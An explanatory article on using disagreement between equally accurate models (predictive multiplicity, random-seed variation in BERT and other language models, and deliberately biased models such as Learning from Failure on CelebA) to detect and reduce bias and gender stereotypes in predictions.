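# Using Disagreement Between Models to Detect Bias and Stereotypes in AI Predictions

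## What model disagreement is and why it might reveal bias

Model disagreement occurs when two or more machine-learning models built for the same task give different outputs for the same input. For example, two credit models may be equally accurate overall, yet one approves a woman's loan and the other refuses it. Fairness researchers compare such models because disagreement can reveal something that an overall score doesn't show. One of the models may rely on a stereotype, or the decision may have depended on a setting that no developer considered. The lender might also have been able to use an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between men and women. But disagreement can also be noise, and models that share a bias may not disagree at all.

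### Classifiers, thresholds and errors

A classifier takes the recorded facts about a case and assigns the case to a category. In lending, the facts might be income and credit history, and the categories might be "will repay" and "will default". Most classifiers first compute a risk score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of the positive outcome. They then predict 1 if the score is at or above a decision threshold and 0 if it is below.

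The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee et al., 2023) sets it at the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. A lender that loses three times as much on a bad loan as on turning away a good customer would use 0.75. A model that scores an applicant 0.76 would then approve the loan, and one that scores the same applicant 0.74 would deny it, so two models can make opposite decisions even when their scores are nearly the same.

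The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, defines the usual yardsticks as probabilities over a population. With $Y$ for the true outcome and $\hat Y$ for the prediction:

$$\text{accuracy}=P(\hat Y=Y)$$

$$\text{false positive rate}=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0),\qquad \text{false negative rate}=P(\hat Y=0\mid Y=1)$$

In lending, a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults, and a false negative is a loan denied to someone who would have repaid. A group disparity is a difference between demographic groups in the rates of these errors or in the selection rate, the share of a group that gets the positive prediction. If a model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the disparity in selection rates is 15 percentage points. Accuracy doesn't measure how errors are distributed across groups, so two equally accurate models can have very different disparities.

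In practice, $Y$ is the recorded outcome, and records can be systematically wrong, which researchers call label bias. A model that reproduces a biased record will score as accurate.

### From the Rashomon effect to predictive multiplicity

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, so training does not necessarily find a single best one. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people testify to the same facts and tell very different stories. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30 candidates for a regression equation. Usually, many of the resulting equations fit within 1% of the best one but lead to different conclusions about which variables are important.

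The effect also occurred in models other than regression. Breiman could get a quite different decision tree (a model that sorts cases through a series of questions) by removing a random 2–3% of the training data, with almost the same test error. Training a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights produced 32 distinct solutions, again with about equal test error.

Breiman argued that when equally good models give different accounts of which variables matter, no single model should be trusted to explain how the world works. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, focused instead on the people affected by the predictions. They introduced the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where models with equal or nearly equal accuracy give some individuals conflicting predictions. Models can also rely on different variables without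 making different predictions. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, cite two credit models that make the same prediction for every applicant, although one relies on gender and the other on income and tax payments.

To count conflicts, one first has to fix which models compete. Let $\hat R(h)$ be the error rate of model $h$ on the available data, $h_0$ the best model of a given type $\mathcal H$ (all linear classifiers, say), and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance. The Rashomon set is then

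$$S_\varepsilon(h_0)=\{h\in\mathcal H:\hat R(h)\le\hat R(h_0)+\varepsilon\}.$$

Comparing only models that perform about equally well matters because a clearly worse model may disagree with the others only because it makes more errors. How close their performance must be is a matter of judgement. Marx and colleagues want a tolerance wide enough to probably include the model that would do best in deployment, since a tiny lead on the available data may vanish on new people. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) also cautions that, with a finite test set, which models qualify depends partly on chance.

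Error rates limit how much models can disagree. With two categories, two models differ on a person only if exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of people on whom they differ cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. For the best model and any competitor in the set, that sum is at most $2\hat R(h_0)+\varepsilon$. A competitor might therefore disagree with the best model on half of all people if the best model errs on 25% of them, but on little more than 4% if it errs on 2%.

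This is only an upper limit, so more accurate models do not always disagree less. Black and colleagues point out that flexible models such as deep networks often gain accuracy by drawing more complex boundaries between categories, and those boundaries shift more with chance differences in training. A developer who switches from a simple model to a flexible one can therefore increase both accuracy and disagreement.

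### Where the differences come from

Almost any decision in building a model can send two otherwise similar models apart.

- The random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as starting weights and data order. Breiman's 32 solutions came from starting weights alone.
- The sample of data determines which patterns a model can pick up. Another draw from the same population gives other patterns, especially for kinds of people who are rare in it.
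- The features are the facts a developer feeds in. One lender's model may include an applicant's postcode and another's may not.
- The type of model matters too: a linear model and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) can reach equal accuracy by different routes.
- The predicted outcome is often a stand-in for what the developer really wants to know. Black and colleagues mention a health system that used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care.
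- Different developers make all of these choices separately.

Disagreement between models built to predict different outcomes is a special case. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) study it as a form of multiplicity in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, while Black and colleagues leave it outside their definition. There is some reason to treat it separately, because a model that predicts cost and a model that predicts health can each be right about its own target, and the dispute is then over which target to use.

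Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee much variety either. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers and classified developers' choices as intentional, conventional or arbitrary. Firms that make the same conventional choices, such as adopting a popular architecture and its default settings, tend to end up with models that behave similarly.

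How much disagreement an auditor finds also depends on what varies between the models. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with a region where half the labels were 0 and half were 1, so good models should split evenly there. They first trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 points, varying only the seed and the settings. The trees behaved similarly even in that region, so the measured disagreement was far too low. When they instead trained each tree on its own resample of the data, 200 trees were enough to get close to the true level of disagreement. An auditor who varies only the seed may therefore miss disagreement because all the models learned the quirks of one dataset.

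### Ambiguity, discrepancy and self-consistency

Marx and colleagues proposed two measures that compare the current model $h_0$ with its competitors across a whole population of $n$ people. The bracket $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in S_\varepsilon(h_0)}\mathbb 1[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)]$$

$$\text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in S_\varepsilon(h_0)}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)]$$

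Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model, which can be a different model for each person. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single competing model replaced the current one. The formulas differ only in whether they take the maximum over competing models before or after averaging across people.

Self-consistency, from Cooper and colleagues, applies to one person at a time. It is the probability that two models drawn at random from a set give that person the same prediction. If $B$ models produce $B_0$ predictions of 0 and $B_1$ predictions of 1, the estimate is

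$$\text{self-consistency}=1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

Self-consistency is the share of model pairs that make the same binary prediction for a given case. With many models, it ranges from about 0.5, when they split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. Cooper and colleagues computed it over models retrained on resampled data, without requiring the models to be equally accurate. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) extends it to Rashomon sets, which are sets of models with nearly equal accuracy.

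Ambiguity counts a person the same way whether one model in a thousand disagrees with the rest or the models split evenly. Self-consistency avoids this weakness. Frohnapfel and colleagues address it by computing a conflict ratio for each person, the share of models in the minority, and counting only people whose ratio exceeds a chosen level. Ambiguity also can only rise as a search finds more models, so a limited search can miss conflicts, although the resulting underestimate can be small. On one recidivism dataset, 500 retrained trees gave an ambiguity of 48%, compared with 52% for the complete set of more than two million near-optimal trees.

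None of the three formulas contains the true outcome. Models can agree perfectly about a person and all be wrong. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, work with an identity that makes the point exactly for models that output numbers. Let $D$ be the average squared difference between the outputs of $f_1$ and $f_2$, let $\bar f$ be the average of the two models, and let MSE stand for mean squared error. Then

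$$D(f_1,f_2)=2\big(\mathrm{MSE}(f_1)+\mathrm{MSE}(f_2)-2\,\mathrm{MSE}(\bar f)\big).$$

Disagreement is thus proportional to the accuracy one would gain by averaging. Where averaging gains nothing, the models already agree, however large their error.

### One hundred people and four classifiers

Marx and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. It has 100 data points, treated here as people, each with two yes-or-no features. The people fall into four blocks of 25, and everyone in a block has the same true outcome.

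| Features $(x_1,x_2)$ | People | True outcome | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | 25 | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | 25 | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | 25 | − | + | − | − | − |

A linear classifier separates the categories with one straight line. The four blocks sit at the corners of a square with the pluses on one diagonal, so no straight line can separate both pluses from both minuses. The best possible line classifies three corners correctly. There are four ways to do that, one for each misclassified corner, and these are classifiers a to d. Each is 75% accurate, so they count as competing models even at a tolerance of zero.

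Any two of the classifiers disagree on the two corners where one of them is wrong, which together contain 50 people. Discrepancy is therefore 50%, the ceiling of twice the 25% error rate. To calculate ambiguity, suppose a bank uses classifier a. Switching to d changes the predictions for the (0, 0) corner, switching to c changes those for (0, 1), and switching to b changes those for (1, 0). Any of these switches changes the predictions for (1, 1). Ambiguity is therefore 100%, because everyone's prediction depends on the choice of model.

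At every corner, three classifiers give one answer and the fourth gives the other, so each person's self-consistency is $1-\frac{2\cdot3\cdot1}{4\cdot3}=0.5$. With only four models, this value doesn't mean that the prediction is a coin toss. The same three-to-one split among a very large number of models would give about 0.63. The majority vote is right about all 100 people because the four classifiers err on different corners. It would not correct the errors of models that erred on the same people.

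Now suppose that a plus means "repays", that the bank lends to everyone its classifier marks plus, and that each person belongs to one of two groups, blue and green. Each block has 10 blue people and 15 green people. Classifiers a and d then approve 75% of each group, and b and c approve 25% of each. Each classifier's error rates are also the same for both groups. No classifier has any group disparity, although the models disagree as much as before.

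The same people could instead be grouped by $x_1$, with blue for $x_1=0$ and green for $x_1=1$. Each group would then have 50 members, half of whom repay.

| Classifier | Blue approved | Green approved | Where the errors fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 100% | 25 green defaulters get loans |
| b | 50% | 0% | 25 green repayers get refusals |
| c | 0% | 50% | 25 blue repayers get refusals |
| d | 100% | 50% | 25 blue defaulters get loans |

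Every classifier now has a disparity of 50 points. Classifier b rejects everyone in the green group and c rejects everyone in the blue group, yet ambiguity, discrepancy and self-consistency are unchanged. Classifiers a and c both favour green, and a and b favour opposite groups, but each pair differs on exactly 50 people. The measures cannot identify the unfair model because they do not take group membership into account.

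### What people infer from disagreement

People nonetheless draw conclusions about fairness from disagreement, and it pays to keep three of them apart because each needs evidence of its own.

The most modest claim is that this person's outcome is arbitrary. To support it, the models must be equally accurate, with no difference that more test data would reveal. The person's self-consistency should also be low across models that someone might plausibly deploy. A single contrary model is weak evidence if it came from a search designed to find one. Even strong evidence of arbitrariness doesn't settle whether it wrongs anyone. Black and colleagues think a refused applicant deserves a justification, and that accuracy cannot justify the refusal when an equally accurate model would have approved her. They report the contrary view of Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who think the problem arises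 when many firms use the same algorithm and it excludes a person everywhere.

These positions are closer than they seem. According to *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Creel and Hellman make an exception where other rights call for non-arbitrary treatment. Criminal courts are an obvious candidate, because a defendant cannot try another judge the way a job applicant can often try another firm. Under either position, an arbitrary outcome is evidence of bias against a group only if a further comparison shows a difference between groups, such as lower self-consistency among women than among men.

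A bolder conclusion is that some models use a stereotype that others do not. Suppose two models guess people's occupations from short biographies, after training on a dataset where nearly all nurses are women. One learns to recognise nurses from descriptions of their work. The other relies on the word "she", which is a shortcut, meaning a pattern in the training data that a model uses in place of relevant evidence. Both do well on ordinary test data because the shortcut nearly always works, but they disagree about male nurses. The main reason to hope that disagreement reveals bias is that it can be concentrated among people who don't fit the pattern, whose cases barely affect overall accuracy.

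Noise can also make models disagree about male nurses, so the cause of the disagreement has to be tested. One test is to change "she" to "he", keep everything else fixed, and see which model's output changes. Another is to collect cases in which gender and job duties suggest different answers. Checking that a model receives no gender field is not enough, because other features can reveal gender. *Classification* explains that many features that each correlate slightly with gender, such as the websites a person visits, can together predict it with high accuracy. Agreement does not show that models are unbiased either, as the two credit models with identical predictions illustrate. In the blue and green example, where $x_1$ is group membership, the four classifiers disagree sharply even though all of them use $x_1$.

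The remaining conclusion is that a model with a smaller group disparity was available. If two models differ on a share $d_{\text{blue}}$ of blue people and a share $d_{\text{green}}$ of green people, their disparities in selection rates can differ by at most $d_{\text{blue}}+d_{\text{green}}$. Models that rarely disagree within either group must therefore have similar disparities. But models that disagree often can also have the same disparity. In the second blue and green arrangement, switching classifiers always changes half of all decisions, and the gap stays at 50 points.

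Showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists requires producing that model and measuring its accuracy and disparity on people who played no part in selecting it. US lending law makes the search for such a model matter in practice, but it also gives developers a reason to make the numbers look good. Ganesh and colleagues warn that developers can overfit a fairness metric by accident or game it on purpose. If a lender trains a thousand models and reports the smallest disparity found on a single test set, that result is partly due to chance.

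## Gender stereotypes in language models that differ only in random seed

Two models that differ only in random seed have the same developer, data and design, so if one relies more heavily on a gender stereotype, the cause must be chance in training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022; preprint November 2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for such differences in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They see the underlying problem as underspecification, meaning that the developer has specified accuracy and left the rest of the model's behaviour to chance.

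### A hundred models for each task

Developers train a model like BERT in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns of English by predicting missing words in a large body of text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. Both stages involve randomness. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each version 20 times for each of two tasks. The 100 resulting models per task therefore came from only five independent pretraining runs.

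In the sentence similarity task, a model reads two sentences and scores how close they are in meaning. The researchers probed for gender with short sentences that differ only in who is doing something. Take "A nurse is walking". The model compares it once with "A woman is walking" and once with "A man is walking", and the difference between the two scores is the similarity delta:

$$\Delta_{\text{nurse}}=\text{sim}(\text{woman},\text{nurse})-\text{sim}(\text{man},\text{nurse})$$

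If a model scores the nurse pair with "woman" at 3.1 and the one with "man" at 2.6, the delta is +0.5, so the model places nurses closer to women. For a plumber, the scores might be 2.2 with "woman" and 2.8 with "man", a delta of −0.6. A model that doesn't associate a profession with either gender should have a delta near zero.

A single delta provides little information, so D'Amour and colleagues calculated deltas for many professions and correlated them with the percentage of women in each, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A correlation of 1 would mean that the deltas rise in a straight line with the percentage of women, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

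The other task was pronoun resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. In the sentence "The plumber phoned the customer because she had finished the repair", "she" is the plumber, because the plumber does the repair. A model that relies on the link between gender and occupation may pick the customer instead, but correctly pick the plumber when "he" replaces "she". Here the delta is the change in the probability that the model assigns to the plumber when the pronoun changes.

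I consider nothing about the plumber's gender relevant to that answer, and this makes pronoun resolution the cleaner test of a shortcut.

The similarity task is more debatable. Most nurses in the United States are women, so someone could defend a small positive delta for nurses as a reasonable guess about who is walking.

On the similarity task, accuracy (the correlation between a model's scores and human ratings) ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90 across the 100 models. The correlation between a model's deltas and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, which means that this share accounts for 9% of the variation in one model's deltas and 49% in another's. On pronoun resolution, accuracy ranged from 0.960 to 0.965, while the correlation with the share of women ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

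D'Amour and colleagues found only a weak link between how accurate these models were at the task and how much they stereotyped, so higher accuracy explains little of the stereotyping. A developer choosing among the models by accuracy would therefore have had almost no control over the degree of stereotyping.

Even at the low ends of the ranges, no model had a correlation near zero on either task. The seed affected how strongly a model associated gender with occupation, but the direction of the association was the same in all 100 models.

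### Finding the main axis of disagreement

The correlations rely on outside knowledge, since someone had to suspect that gender mattered and find the labour statistics. D'Amour and colleagues also analysed the disagreement between models directly. They applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main pattern in a large table of numbers, to the similarity scores of 20 models fine-tuned from a single pretrained version of BERT.

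The method starts by removing whatever the models have in common. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score that model $i$ gives to sentence pair $j$, and $\bar s_j$ the average score for that pair across all the models. The deviation is $d_{ij}=s_{ij}-\bar s_j$. The analysis then looks for a weight $w_j$ for each sentence pair, with the squared weights adding up to 1, that spreads the models out as far as possible:

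$$\max_{w}\ \sum_i\Big(\sum_j w_j d_{ij}\Big)^2$$

The inner sum is model $i$'s position on the axis. Dividing the maximum by $\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}^2$ gives the share of all disagreement that lies along that axis.

Invented scores for three models and four sentence pairs show how this works.

| Sentence pair | Average score | Deviation of A | Deviation of B | Deviation of C | Weight on main axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
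| woman, nurse | 3.0 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| man, nurse | 2.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| woman, plumber | 2.3 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| man, plumber | 2.7 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

Each model's position on the axis is the weighted sum of its deviations, which is +0.6 for A, −0.6 for B and 0 for C. This axis accounts for 75% of the disagreement. The other 25% comes from C scoring every pair a little higher than average, which has nothing to do with gender. A person has to work out what the axis represents by comparing the pairs that have large positive weights with those that have large negative weights. Here, the stereotypical pairs are at one end and the counter-stereotypical pairs are at the other.

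In the real data, the main axis accounted for 22% of the variation between models, and the sentence pairs at its extremes matched gender stereotypes. Twenty models can differ from their average along at most 19 independent axes, so an even spread would give each axis about 5%. The main axis had more than four times that share, but most of the disagreement was along other axes.

D'Amour and colleagues showed that the models' differences on sentences about gender and work were not just random noise. This is useful, but it doesn't show that disagreement can uncover a stereotype nobody was looking for, because the researchers had built the sentences to probe gender. When sentences vary mainly in gender and profession, the models have few other things to disagree about. A proper test would start with ordinary sentences and ask someone unaware of the hypothesis to describe what the extremes have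 in common.

The subtraction step also removes any stereotype that the models share. In the invented example, the average scores put nurses closer to women and plumbers closer to men, each by 0.4. If all three models gave those scores, every deviation would be zero and the analysis would not detect either stereotype.

### Skin conditions and the permutation test

Seeds can also change how well a model works for different groups. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to recognise skin conditions from photographs, again varying only the seed, and compared their accuracy by patients' skin type. In a later summary, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) reported that performance within skin types varied across seeds, even though overall performance was stable.

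Some variation of this kind is inevitable in a small group. Suppose two models are equally good in general, but on 10% of photographs one is right and the other wrong. In a group of 100 patients, that is about ten photographs, and chance differences in which model gets each one right will typically produce a gap of about three percentage points between the models. In a group of 3,000, the typical gap from chance is about 0.6 points. The smallest group will therefore tend to show the widest spread even if skin type makes no difference.

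D'Amour and colleagues therefore used a permutation test, which estimates how much spread chance alone would produce. In outline, such a test works like this:

1. For each photograph, record which of the ten models were right, and keep those ten results together.
2. Calculate each model's accuracy on one skin type, and measure how widely the ten accuracies spread.
3. Shuffle the skin-type labels among the photographs. Each type keeps its original size but now contains a random selection of patients.
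4. Measure the spread again, and repeat the shuffle thousands of times.
5. Count how often a shuffled group has a spread at least as wide as the real one. That proportion is the p-value.

A small p-value means that a random group of the same size would rarely show so much disagreement, but it doesn't establish that skin colour is the reason. If patients with one skin type also tend to have conditions that are hard to diagnose, shuffling the labels breaks up that pattern too. When the group is small, a large p-value is weak evidence that there is no difference, because the test could easily miss a real one.

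D'Amour and Heller note that some of the skin type labels may be wrong, because laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated them from old photographs. Random labeling errors mix the groups together, so they would usually make a real difference between them harder to see.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applied the same reasoning to speech recognition, comparing six versions of a speech language model that differed only in seed. Black speakers had the worst results at every level of compression tested. For this group, the spread between versions was 2.7 times as wide as the uncertainty interval calculated from a single version. That interval accounts for the choice of speakers in the test set, but not for random variation in training. An auditor who tests one model and reports the usual interval is therefore overconfident about how the training method treats that group.

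The researchers compared the two versions furthest apart only to illustrate the size of the effect, because they had picked that pair after seeing the results. Their evidence that the seed mattered came from a permutation test on all the results.

### Twenty-five versions of BERT

Five pretrainings are too few to reliably estimate how often a seed produces a strongly stereotyped model. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, including D'Amour, pretrained and released 25 versions of BERT with different seeds. They trained five pronoun-resolution models for each version and tested them on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences covering 60 occupations.

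Accuracy was again steady, at 62.6% with a margin of 1.2 points. It was far below the 96% in the earlier experiment because Sellam and colleagues measured it on the Winogender sentences, which are harder than ordinary text. The correlation with occupational statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the pretraining seed. Some of this variation came from training the pronoun models, but the pretraining seed also contributed substantially. The correlations for seeds 0 and 1 differed by 0.203 (p = 0.009).

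Sixty occupations are still a small sample, so the team developed the Multi-Bootstrap, a procedure that accounts for chance in the choice of both seeds and test examples. It draws 25 seeds at random from the 25 available, allowing repeats, and draws a new set of test examples the same way. It averages the results for that combination, then repeats the process many times. The spread of the averages shows how much the conclusion depends on the particular seeds and examples.

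The researchers tested a remedy called counterfactual data augmentation, which swaps gendered pronouns at random in the training text so that "she" no longer appears more often than "he" near "nurse". After a further 50,000 training steps on this text, the average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). Accuracy fell by 0.004, which was not statistically significant. This indicates that the stereotype contributed little to performance on the task. The drop in correlation is stronger evidence of a shortcut than disagreement alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the effect shrank.

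Pretraining from scratch on the altered text seemed to help more, with an average correlation of 0.192. The additional improvement looked convincing in an analysis that accounted only for the choice of seeds, with a p-value of 0.005. When the Multi-Bootstrap also accounted for the choice of occupations, the p-value rose to 0.132, so the apparent gain could easily have come from the particular 60 occupations in the test.

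### Stereotype benchmarks and newer models

Researchers also measure stereotypes without fine-tuning a model for any task, often with the benchmarks StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both pair a stereotypical sentence with one that is not and measure how often a model assigns the stereotypical one a higher probability. A score of 50% means no overall preference. D'Amour and colleagues ran their five pretrained models on StereoSet and found that the scores varied by up to 3.35 points.

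Models with similar overall scores can still disagree about many individual sentences. Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, pretrained five versions of BERT in each of two sizes. The models' overall StereoSet scores were stable, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But on many sentence pairs, three models favored one sentence and two favored the other, a self-consistency of only 0.4. If each model's preference were random, with equal odds for either sentence, about five in eight pairs would split this way.

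Scores for particular categories were less stable than the totals. On CrowS-Pairs, the religion score for the smaller models averaged 68.9%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. On StereoSet, the same models scored 51.8% for religion, close to neutral. When two benchmarks give such different scores for the same models, a difference between seeds on either one is hard to interpret.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, reached a similar view with models closer in design to current chatbots, which generate text one word at a time. They trained nine new versions of Pythia, an open language model, at each of five sizes. Gender-bias scores varied considerably between seeds, but they suspect that small benchmarks and poor test items explain this better than real differences in bias.

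In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that differed only in random seed. Each had 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. Gender scores varied by 4.38 points on CrowS-Pairs and 4.71 on StereoSet. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points, which the researchers take as a sign that overall scores hide larger differences.

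That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the physical appearance category has only 72 sentence pairs. If ten models each chose the stereotypical sentence with the same 57% probability, independently on every pair, their scores would typically span about 18 percentage points. The expected span would be narrower for models trained on the same text, because they will agree on some pairs. But physical appearance was the most variable of the nine named categories, and with nine categories, one is likely to look unusual by chance.

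Another reason not to pick the seed with the best bias score is that its training may have gone wrong. The model closest to neutral was seed 3 on CrowS-Pairs, at 50.09%, and seed 4 on StereoSet, at 56.55%. Van der Wal and colleagues had already identified both runs as outliers in accuracy, with sudden spikes in error during training. Without those two, the CrowS-Pairs scores span only 2 points.

Yahia and colleagues also suggest why models trained with different seeds have so much in common. In related models, they compared each sentence pair with the training text and found that the models tended to prefer stereotypes whose words appeared together more often. This relationship was absent before training and consistent from step 2,000 onwards. A new seed changes the order of the training text but not the associations in it. Models from different developers can also share stereotypes when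 they learn from similar text.

Fine-tuning experiments support the same conclusion. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model, one of Meta's open models, with three seeds on each of two datasets. The average change in its bias measure differed by 0.38 between the datasets, while the standard deviation between seeds was 0.013 for one and 0.024 for the other. At least on that average, which covers 24 social groups, the choice of data mattered far more than the seed. However, three seeds can't rule out a rare outlier, and the average may hide shifts in individual groups that cancel out.

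The correlation with occupational statistics measures whether a model ranks professions in line with the workforce, so it doesn't change if the model leans towards women by the same amount in every profession. This limitation matters more for newer models. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a general lean towards women in OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They compared versions from successive stages of training, using prompts that asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations but didn't state the workers' gender. The odds that a character was a woman were 3.14 times as high in the final version as in the pretrained one. Women were overrepresented relative to the US workforce except in heavily male occupations, yet the differences between stereotypically male and female jobs persisted. An auditor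 could miss the shift towards women by checking only the correlation, or wrongly conclude from the overall share of women that the stereotype had gone.

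## Face photographs and the use of a deliberately biased model

A new random seed changes how heavily a model relies on a shortcut, but only by chance. Researchers can instead deliberately train one model to exaggerate the shortcut, and use it only to find examples rather than deploy it. When its prediction disagrees with the recorded label, the shortcut probably gives the wrong answer for that example. Researchers can then train a second model with more emphasis on such examples.

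### Blond men in CelebA

The usual test case is CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels for 40 attributes, including hair colour and gender. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, less than 1%, show blond men. A network that uses a masculine face as evidence against blond hair could therefore misclassify every blond man and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

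Worst-group accuracy makes this failure visible. It divides the test photographs into four groups by hair colour and gender, and takes the accuracy of the group that does worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}\,P(\hat Y=Y\mid \text{group}=g)$$

An ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% in the worst group, which is worse than random guessing.

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy, Group DRO, trains the network to reduce the loss (the penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions) on whichever group currently has the highest loss. When they also stopped training early, worst-group accuracy rose to 88.3%, and average accuracy was 91.8%. But Group DRO needs a gender label for every training photograph, so someone must already suspect that gender is the problem.

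### Learning from Failure

In *Learning from Failure* (2020), Nam, Cha and colleagues tried to do without those labels. They started with experiments on coloured handwritten digits, in which colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit scored only 50% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, while a network trained on unbiased images scored 96%. A network trained to name the colour instead scored almost 100%, although the two attributes were just as strongly linked. The link reduced accuracy only when the misleading attribute was easier to learn than the right one.

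The order of learning also differed. When the shortcut was harmful, the loss on images that followed it fell quickly to near zero, while the loss on images that contradicted it rose at first and fell only later.

Learning from Failure (LfF) uses this difference to train two networks side by side. The biased network uses a loss called generalised cross-entropy, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1:

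$$\text{GCE}=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

The gradient of this loss, which determines how much an example changes the network, is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p^q$. Suppose the biased network gives the label "blond" a probability $p$ of 0.9 for a blond woman and 0.1 for a blond man. Under the ordinary loss, the man's photograph has nine times as much effect on the network's score as the woman's. With $q=0.7$, it has only about twice as much. If his probability falls to 0.01, his photograph has less than half the effect of hers. Because the data also contain far more blond women, the network learns almost nothing from the people who contradict its shortcut.

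The second network trains on the same photographs with the ordinary loss, but gives each one a weight called the relative difficulty:

$$W=\frac{\text{loss}_B}{\text{loss}_B+\text{loss}_D}$$

Here $\text{loss}_B$ is the biased network's loss on that photograph, $\text{loss}_D$ is the second network's, and each equals $-\ln p$. Some invented probabilities show the effect.

| Photograph, labelled "blond" | Biased network's $p$ | Second network's $p$ | Weight $W$ |
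|---|---|---|---|
| Blond woman | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Blond man | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Dark-haired man, wrongly labelled | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The blond man counts four times as much as the blond woman in training. As the second network gets better at recognising blond men, $\text{loss}_D$ falls and their weight rises towards 1, so training continues to emphasise them. The method's main weakness is that the wrongly labelled man also gets a high weight.

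On CelebA, Nam and colleagues measured combined accuracy on blond men and dark-haired women, the two groups that don't fit the correlation between hair and gender. Accuracy rose from 52.5% with ordinary training to 81.2% with LfF, close to the 83.4% that Group DRO reached using gender labels. On a harder task, detecting heavy make-up, accuracy on the photographs that didn't fit the correlation with gender rose from 33.8% to 45.5%, which is still worse than guessing.

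The exaggeration was essential. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with the ordinary loss instead, LfF's accuracy on the coloured digits dropped from 74% to 50%, no better than with no remedy. Sagawa and colleagues' results suggest why. Their ordinary network classified at least 99.9% of the training photographs in every group correctly, because it had memorised the blond men in the training set without learning to recognise new ones. Such a network disagrees with almost no training labels, so its disagreements cannot be used to find the rare examples.

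### Sampling by disagreement probability

Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, kept the exaggerated model but replaced the weight with one derived from an explicit goal. They want to minimise the larger of two average losses, one over examples that follow the shortcut and one over examples that break it. As long as the second loss is larger, this amounts to training only on the examples that break the shortcut. Nobody knows which those are, so the method substitutes the probability that the biased model disagrees with the recorded label $y$ of a photograph $x$:

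$$P(\text{disagree})=1-p_{\text{bias}}(y\mid x)$$

The chance of drawing a photograph at each step of training is its disagreement probability divided by the sum over all photographs. Suppose there are 100 photographs, made up of 98 blond women like the one above, the blond man and the wrongly labelled man. The disagreement probability is 0.05 for each woman, 0.95 for the blond man and 0.97 for the wrongly labelled man, for a total of 6.82. Each man's chance of being drawn therefore rises from 1% to about 14%.

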